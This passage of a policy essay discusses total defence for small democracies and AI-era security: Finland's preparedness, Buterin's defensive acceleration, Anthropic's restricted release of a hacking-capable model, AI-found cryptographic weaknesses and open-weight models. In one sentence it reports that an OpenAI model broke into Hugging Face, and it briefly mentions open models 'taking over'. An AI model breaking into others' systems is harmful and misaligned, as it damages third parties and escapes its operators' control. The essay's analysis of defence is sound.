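Sharp's strategy depends on the occupier needing people, and AI may reduce that need. Planners often assume that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 100,000 for a country of five million. If cameras, drones and software let each soldier or police officer do the work of five, the occupier needs only 20,000. It can also identify strike organisers from their messages and movements before the strike begins.

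China's surveillance of its Xinjiang region, the largest experiment so far, suggests that surveillance still takes many people. China has filled the region with cameras, checkpoints and software that flags suspicious behaviour. Yet the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold found that the authorities there advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in about a year, during 2016 and 2017. People had to staff the checkpoints, enter the data and question anyone the software flagged, though current AI could do much more of that work.

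AI would replace some workers sooner than others. An occupier could probably run a tax office or a censor's department with software and a few loyal supervisors, but it would have much more trouble replacing electricians, nurses and dockworkers. A resistance plan written today should therefore rely less on office workers than Sharp's did and more on people who keep physical things running. Even their refusal to work is useless if the occupier wants only the land and is willing to drive the population out.

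A country can also prepare by limiting the records an occupier could use. In the Netherlands, thorough population registers helped the Germans find Jews during the Second World War. Members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry in 1943 but destroyed only part of it. This history strengthens Tang's argument against central databases, because an invader could seize a register that a trustworthy government had built for good reasons. If the small democracy keeps copies of its essential records abroad, it can prepare to erase the ones at home.

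### Costs, duties and allies

Total defence is expensive, even though stockpiles are cheap. Finland will spend €7.7 billion on defence in 2026 (Niemelä, 2026, *Suomi käyttää tänä vuonna puolustusmenoihin 7,7 miljardia euroa*). Reuters reported in April that the government planned to raise defence spending from 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2025 to 3.2 per cent by 2030 while cutting other expenditure. The defence ministry estimates that preparedness and security work outside the ministry comes to another 2.4 per cent of GDP (Chomsky, *Finland’s Ministry of Defence says defence and security-related spending will exceed NATO’s*). Some of that work would probably exist anyway, and a NATO spending target gives governments a reason to count generously.

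Conscripts' time is another cost that budgets mostly leave out. With the usual mix of service lengths, 20,000 conscripts serve an average of about 256 days each, or 14,000 years in total. If they could otherwise have earned €30,000 a year each, they give up about €420 million, ten times what Finland spends annually on stockpiling. A country that can't afford all of this could still copy the stockpiles, repair plans and leadership courses.

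Conscription is also the hardest part to reconcile with a free society. In Finland it applies only to men. Those who refuse to bear arms can choose civilian service, but it lasts 347 days, more than twice as long as the shortest military service, and Amnesty International has criticised this as a punishment. A few dozen to 200 men a year refuse both and face a sentence of up to six months, which they usually serve at home with an electronic tag. *Finland Plans Wider Reserve Duty* (Teige, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government proposed sending reservists on refresher training to Sweden, Norway or the Baltic Sea without their separate consent.

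These are real losses of liberty, but they have not turned Finland into a garrison state. Freedom House, an American group that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, has repeatedly given it full marks. By law, the state can call up an ordinary reservist for no more than 80 days of refresher training in a lifetime. An army of citizens is also harder to use for a coup than a fleet of drones. The arrangement depends on consent, and in 2024, 78 per cent of Finns said they were prepared to fight if the country came under attack. Péria-Peigné's interviewees could explain this willingness only by saying "it's in our DNA", which offers little guidance to a country that wants to copy it.

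Total defence doesn't remove the need for soldiers or allies either. Finland joined NATO in 2023 and Sweden in 2024. Both had long planned to defend themselves outside an alliance, so they presumably understood the limits of that approach.

### A blockade, cyberattacks and a false surrender

Suppose the larger neighbour wants the small democracy to give up its alliance. It announces that it will inspect every ship bound for the main port, and insurers stop covering the voyage. The same night, someone cuts the undersea cables, hackers shut off the power in half the country, and a convincing fake video shows the president ordering the army to lay down its arms.

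Ukraine faced a crude version of that video in March 2022. Officials had warned two weeks earlier that a faked surrender might appear, and when it did, President Zelensky quickly posted a real video to deny it. Sweden has an even simpler defence, a rule it sent to every household in a 2018 brochure: "All information to the effect that resistance is to cease is false." Taiwan put a similar rule in its civil defence handbook in 2025. The rule works however good the fake is, because nobody has to judge whether the video is real. But it would make a real ceasefire harder to announce, so the government should agree in advance on how it would confirm one. The rule also doesn't protect against the many smaller lies, such as a cloned voice telling a mother that her son's unit has deserted.

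Battery radios matter most on the first night, because people without the internet can't use a fact-checking service. Over the next three days, households live on what they have at home. If the small democracy is as well prepared as Finland, about two million of its people have no emergency kit, and volunteers have to reach the old and the ill among them first. Meanwhile, if the power company has kept clean copies of its control software, engineers use them to restore electricity.

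After that the outcome depends on stocks. With Finland's, the country would have:

| Supply | How long it lasts at normal use |
|---|---|
| Food and water in prepared homes | 3 days |
| Imported medicines held by companies | Just over a month |
| Oil products | 5 months |
| Grain | 9 months |

Rationing can make these stocks last longer, and halving oil use would make the oil last ten months. But the stocks depend on one another, because nine months of grain cannot feed people if the mills have no electricity and the lorries have no diesel.

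Taiwan would be in much more trouble, because it imports nearly all its energy and generates almost half its electricity from gas. In 2025 the law required gas importers to hold only about 11 days' supply. Coal would last longer, but the government would soon have to decide which factories and neighbourhoods to cut off.

Stockpiles cannot end a neighbour's naval blockade. Finland receives about 95 per cent of its trade by sea, and Péria-Peigné reports that Finnish planners think they could cope with a temporary interruption but not a lasting one. The small democracy or its allies would have to reopen the route with missiles and drone boats, as Ukraine did, send an allied convoy, or put enough pressure on the neighbour to make it lift the blockade. If the country had reserves of oil and grain like Finland's, its allies would have months to organise this, but if it depended on gas as Taiwan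 does, they would have less than two weeks before power cuts became severe.

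## Technology that favours defenders

The drone boats that could reopen the small democracy's port would be available only because engineers had built such boats before the blockade began. Some writers want to rely less on luck, and propose making free societies safer by influencing which technologies arrive first and who has them.

In 2002, Nick Bostrom coined the term *differential technological development* for speeding up technologies that reduce danger, especially those that protect people from other technologies, and slowing down those that increase danger. He later argued that if research continues, people will eventually develop every important technology that is possible. Giving up a dangerous invention may therefore only delay it, but people can still change the order in which inventions arrive. For example, Bostrom wanted defences against advanced nanotechnology in place before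 many independent powers had nanotechnology weapons.

The length of the gap between a weapon and the defence against it matters more than the general pace of development. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 2030 and the defence against it in 2034, with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in each of the four years between. The total risk is 19 per cent (1 − 0.95^4). Bringing the defence forward by three years cuts it to 5 per cent, and so does delaying the weapon by three years. Bringing both forward by three years leaves the risk at 19 per cent.

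Jervis's four situations show how states behave under a given offence-defence balance. Bostrom's idea treats that balance as partly a matter of choice.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) turned a similar idea into a programme called *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. Buterin was responding to the investor Marc Andreessen, who had called for faster technological progress in general. He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, and that companies maximising profit won't find the right direction by themselves.

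The "d" can also stand for "decentralisation", which is Buterin's main addition to Bostrom's principle. Buterin wants technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. A worldwide network of cameras might prevent some terrorist attacks, but it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it. Bostrom has considered mass surveillance as a possible last resort against very destructive technologies.

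Before writing the essay, he asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather see a technology too dangerous for everyone to use freely monopolised by one organisation or delayed by ten years. Large majorities chose the delay, whichever monopolist he named. His followers are not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that people might have little trust in any single organisation to control such a technology.

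He divides defence into four parts:

| Part | Threat | Example of a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Bombardment, blockade, power cuts | Local electricity generation |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Air filters, vaccines |
| Cyber | Break-ins, theft, sabotage | Secure software, encryption |
| Information | Lies and manipulation | Tools that help people check a claim |

Buterin separates cyber defence from information defence because people readily agree on who the attacker is when someone empties a bank account, but often disagree about which claims are lies. Information defence should therefore help people judge claims for themselves, as Taiwan's volunteer fact-checkers do.

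The physicist Michael Nielsen liked this mixture, and wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that it brought together many ideas that people often think are in tension. Some tension remains, though, because a technology has to be both defensive and decentralised to qualify. Satellite internet can keep a country online after someone cuts its cables, but it may leave the country dependent on one company.

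### Open weights and split control

Buterin has since applied the programme more directly to AI. In February 2026 he proposed tools for running language models on people's own machines, along with private payments and stronger cryptographic privacy, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Vitalik Buterin advocates Ethereum-based decentralized AI alternative* (2026). His November essay, which grew out of his dispute with Scott Alexander, discussed the most capable models. He claimed only "medium confidence" in any of it.

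Buterin sympathised with companies that publish open-weight models, in China and elsewhere. If a few firms control the best AI, countries depend on them, and he pointed out that these firms' plans for sharing the wealth focus on people in their own countries, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Open models would also make defensive tools more widely available. He would combine open models with cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight, EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported.

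He separately suggested a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights (its trained parameters) among several countries. No single organisation could then easily control the whole model. In one version, the computers in each country would do their part of every calculation and pass the result on.

Suppose three countries each hold a third of the weights, and thieves have a 10 per cent chance of robbing each site in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves get the whole model that year is 0.1 per cent. Each country can also stop the model by switching off its part, which is useful if another country tries to misuse it. But a power cut at any one site also stops the model. If each site works 95 per cent of the time and outages are independent, all three work at once only 86 per cent of the time.

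The arrangement would also be slow, because a model produces text one fragment of a word at a time and every fragment has to pass through all the parts. A signal needs about a tenth of a second to travel 20,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so the model could produce at most about ten fragments a second in any one conversation, though the computers could handle many conversations at once. A harder problem is that whoever trains the model may keep a copy.

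Nobody can both publish a model's weights and keep them divided, so the two proposals make sense together only if they apply to different models. Developers would publish the weights of models whose misuse defenders can handle and split control of the rest. The programme then needs a way to tell the two kinds apart before publication, because a company can't withdraw a published model.

### Mythos and Glasswing

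Cybersecurity offers the best test so far, because AI companies have tried giving defenders a powerful new tool first. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that helped Firefox's developers fix a record number of bugs. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos had independently found and exploited *zero-day* flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It could also combine several flaws into one attack.

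Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the project as a "differential access program". This is close to Bostrom's principle, except that Anthropic controlled the order in which customers got one technology. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI later took a similar approach, announcing in September that it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers.

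Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a clear improvement over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many steps. But Tom Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, pointed out that the tests could not establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

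*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in exploiting flaws, meaning turning them into working attacks. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them, which could by itself have increased the number found.

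Glasswing gave the chosen defenders only a short head start. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the AI Security Institute's July estimate that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap is counted from April, open models about as capable as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November.

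Governments and companies expected little more time than that. In June, the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies described a "limited window" (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

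### Finding flaws and fixing them

Finding a software flaw protects users only once someone repairs it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and their time for repairs doesn't grow with the number of flaws reported. Suppose the maintainers of a group of programs can repair 30 flaws a month. If AI reports 5,000 at once, repairing them all would take almost 14 years. The maintainers can repair the most dangerous flaws first, so the risk should fall faster than the number of unrepaired flaws.

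When attackers and defenders can use the same AI to find software flaws, which side gains depends largely on how many the defenders repair. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the defenders' AI finds 90. If they repair all 90, an attacker whose AI finds 90 per cent of the rest will find nine. If they repair only 4 per cent of the 90, the attacker will find about 87. Flaws that one AI misses are probably hard for another to find too, which would help the defenders further. Attackers therefore need not win just because both sides can use the same model. Defenders can read their own code, get the model first and remove a flaw for every user at once, but they lose these advantages if they leave the flaw in place.

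A surge in discoveries of software flaws can also lead to more attacks. Suppose attackers exploit 1.4 per cent of the flaws recorded each year. If AI doubles the number recorded from 50,000 to 100,000 and the share stays the same, the number exploited doubles from 700 to 1,400. The share would fall if the extra flaws were mostly trivial. Many of the extra flaws would be old ones that defenders could at last repair.

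Releasing a fix can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Suppose half of the servers still exposed install the fix each week. If attackers need four weeks to build an attack, about 6 per cent of servers will still be exposed when it is ready, compared with 91 per cent if AI lets them build it in a day.

### Software with proofs

Defenders would not have to win such races if the software had never contained the flaw. In *formal verification*, engineers specify a property the software should have, such as never reading memory it isn't allowed to access, and then prove mathematically that the software has that property. A small program called a proof checker checks each step, so people can rely on a proof written by an AI they don't trust, as long as they trust the checker and agree that the property is the right one.

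A proof can cover more cases than anyone could test. A function that takes a single 64-bit number has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years.

Formally verifying software, which means proving mathematically that it meets its specification, has taken too much labour to be practical for most programs. The seL4 kernel, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years to verify. AI that writes the proofs could greatly reduce this labour. Widely used libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, would be the best place to start because one proof would protect many programs.

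The guarantees are narrow. A proof that a program never reads forbidden memory doesn't cover faulty chips or an employee who gives away a password, and engineers may be able to prove the property only for inputs up to a set size. Unlike most defences, though, a proof holds within its limits even against an attacker with much better AI, because the flaw the attacker would look for doesn't exist.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

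Some flaws cannot be repaired quickly. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, organisations have to replace the affected methods with *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies will switch their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

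The companies told the US government about their findings and restricted access to them. Johnson pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods, or explained whether the discoveries break them or only weaken the assumptions behind them. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat", but the same day it said in a joint statement with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both descriptions would be accurate if the attack were impractical today but likely to improve.

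**Keeping a weakness secret.** A government that could read everyone else's encrypted messages would have a large advantage in intelligence, but only while it left the weakness in the encryption unfixed. Its own hospitals and banks use the same encryption, so they would stay exposed too. The NSA took a similar risk when it kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built an attack tool, EternalBlue, to exploit it. Someone obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to lock computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, although Microsoft had released a fix in March.

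The agency behaved differently in the 1970s, when it and IBM knew of a powerful method, not yet discovered by academics, for attacking ciphers. They kept the method secret but made sure that a new American encryption standard could resist it. Academic cryptographers did not publish the method until around 1990.

The current secret is unlikely to last as long, given that two companies found weaknesses separately within months. If other researchers have a 5 per cent chance each month of making the same discovery, the chance that somebody makes it is 30 per cent within seven months and 84 per cent within three years. Secrecy can last through a quick switch, but probably not a slow one. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them later, so every month of delay adds to what they may eventually learn.

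Cryptographers normally publish attacks because people trust a method more after it has withstood them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes one attack that seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and another that worked against a deliberately shortened version of AES, a common cipher. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at finding such attacks, because the world is choosing its new cryptographic methods now.

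Openness is harder to justify when banks and governments already depend on the cryptographic method. Mallory Knodel argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to* (2026) that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Her example is a different Anthropic discovery, which the company shared privately in November and published at the end of the month. It concerns *lattices*, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum methods. The cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson explains in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (2026) that Anthropic found a procedure that could theoretically solve some of the puzzles these methods rely on. Johnson reports that the weakness is not serious enough to stop using them. Still, organisations should build systems that let them replace a cryptographic method again. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also wants adaptable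 defences, according to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026).

**Sharing it with those who can act** gives defenders most of what they need, because an engineer can switch to post-quantum methods without knowing how the attack works. The companies chose a version of this option.

But if the affected methods are kept secret, an engineer with 500 systems to convert doesn't know which to convert first. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the agency in charge of civilian standards had said almost nothing and that, as he understood it, the experts who knew were sworn to secrecy. With so little information available, rumours spread, including fears that banks were days from disaster.

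The restrictions may also spread. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Paul Grubbs (2026), a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that the NSA had asked AI companies to pause their research on breaking cryptography, except for small teams working with the agency. He fears that such limits could stifle independent research and give the NSA the control over the field that it has sought for decades. The companies oppose slowing legitimate research, and *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger.

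Sharing the details privately and warning everyone else was probably the right first step, but the secrecy needs an end date. Google's security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Ninety days is too short to replace cryptography across the internet, but the companies could name the affected methods by a set date and publish the attack once critical systems had switched. Without a timetable, two companies and a few officials decide for everyone how long to wait. A new group of 21 cryptographers, described in CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*, could at least give them independent advice.

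The episode also gives supporters of superiority one of their better arguments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that some AI discoveries could be terrifying if American companies with closed models did not have a large lead. If a hostile government had found these weaknesses first, nobody would have received a warning. But the lead protected people because the discoverers told defenders to move, and it would not have protected them if the leader had kept the discovery for spying.

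### Air, sewage and vaccines

The case for biological defence is simpler, because some of the tools are almost useless for attack. An air filter removes a new virus from a classroom as readily as an old one, and nobody has to identify the virus first. If each infected person infects 1.5 others, one case leads to about 58 new cases in the tenth round of infection. If filters and ventilation cut transmission by 40 per cent, each person infects only 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. A 40 per cent cut is optimistic for filters alone, since people also infect each other at home and in places without filters.

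Monitoring for outbreaks gives other defences more time. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier means finding it when about 25 times fewer people are infected. Laboratories can test sewage for the genetic material of viruses. Sewage mixes waste from thousands of people and so reveals little about any one of them, which makes testing it much easier to reconcile with a free society than tracking everyone's phone.

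Vaccines take longer to reach people. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Most of the time went on trials and manufacturing, which AI can shorten less easily than design. Vaccine research also favours defenders less clearly than air filters do, because studying how a virus escapes immunity can help someone make a more dangerous one.

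### Open models and slow defenders

The strongest argument against Buterin's sympathy for open models is that attackers can download them too, and the makers can't see how attackers use them. Scott Alexander, who describes himself as neutral about open weights, thinks the danger of open models taking over is limited as long as closed models stay about six months ahead. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that if the closed models are aligned, their makers can use them in those months to warn people and prepare. The same reasoning applies to misuse.

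Whether six months is enough depends on the defence:

| Defence | Time to put it in place |
|---|---|
| Emergency software fix | Days to weeks for most users |
| New vaccine, as with Covid | About 11 months to first authorisation |
| New cryptography at Anthropic and OpenAI | About 7 months at most in a hurry, several years as planned |
| Better air filters in most buildings | Probably years |

Defenders benefit most in software, provided that maintainers can keep up with fixing the flaws AI finds. A six-month lead over attackers would be too short for a vaccine. The case for publishing a model that helps with hacking is therefore stronger than for one that helps with making diseases, at least until countries have filters and monitoring in place.

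An open-weight model also helped the defenders after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial models, but they would not process the attacker's commands because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker. It completed the investigation with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on its own machines, according to Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*. Coin Center lobbies for cryptocurrency and favours open systems generally, but the example is a good one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

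If AI developers could verify who is a defender, they would not have to choose between refusing everyone and serving everyone. Glasswing's list of partners was a crude way to do this. It favoured large companies, though a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used software library may need the model more than they do.

Adoption is slow partly because of money. A water company that delays a repair saves money now, while its customers bear much of the risk. Governments could set deadlines for repairs, as Finland requires essential firms to plan for disruption. They could also pay for work on open-source code that everyone uses. AI can write many of the fixes, though someone still has to check that a fix doesn't break a hospital's software.

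### A much stronger opponent

Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate technology with few restraints, has a more basic objection that decentralised defences may be too slow and fragmented to matter, according to a summary of his debate with Buterin by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If one actor gains AI far beyond everyone else's, thousands of separate defenders may each be too weak to stop it, with nobody in charge of coordinating them.

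The objection is convincing for defences that depend on outthinking the attacker. A weaker AI searching for intruders will probably miss a stronger one that is hiding. Proofs and filters don't depend on outthinking the attacker. A much more capable AI still can't get a virus through a working filter, although it might find a way round it.

Wider defences also make the first months of a lead less useful, which gives rivals time to catch up or governments time to act. But if the stronger actor keeps improving faster than others can build defences, the protection will not last, and Buterin's programme does not fully solve this problem. Supporters of military superiority and supporters of agreements with rivals therefore have reason to keep working on their own approaches.

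The small democracy could adopt much of this programme cheaply. It could run verified software in its power stations, monitor its sewage and keep an open model on its own computers in case the cables are cut. Its neighbour might still bomb the power stations, but the democracy can attribute an open attack, its allies can see it and its army can prepare for it. If a hacker shuts down the same power stations, it may be unclear who was responsible.
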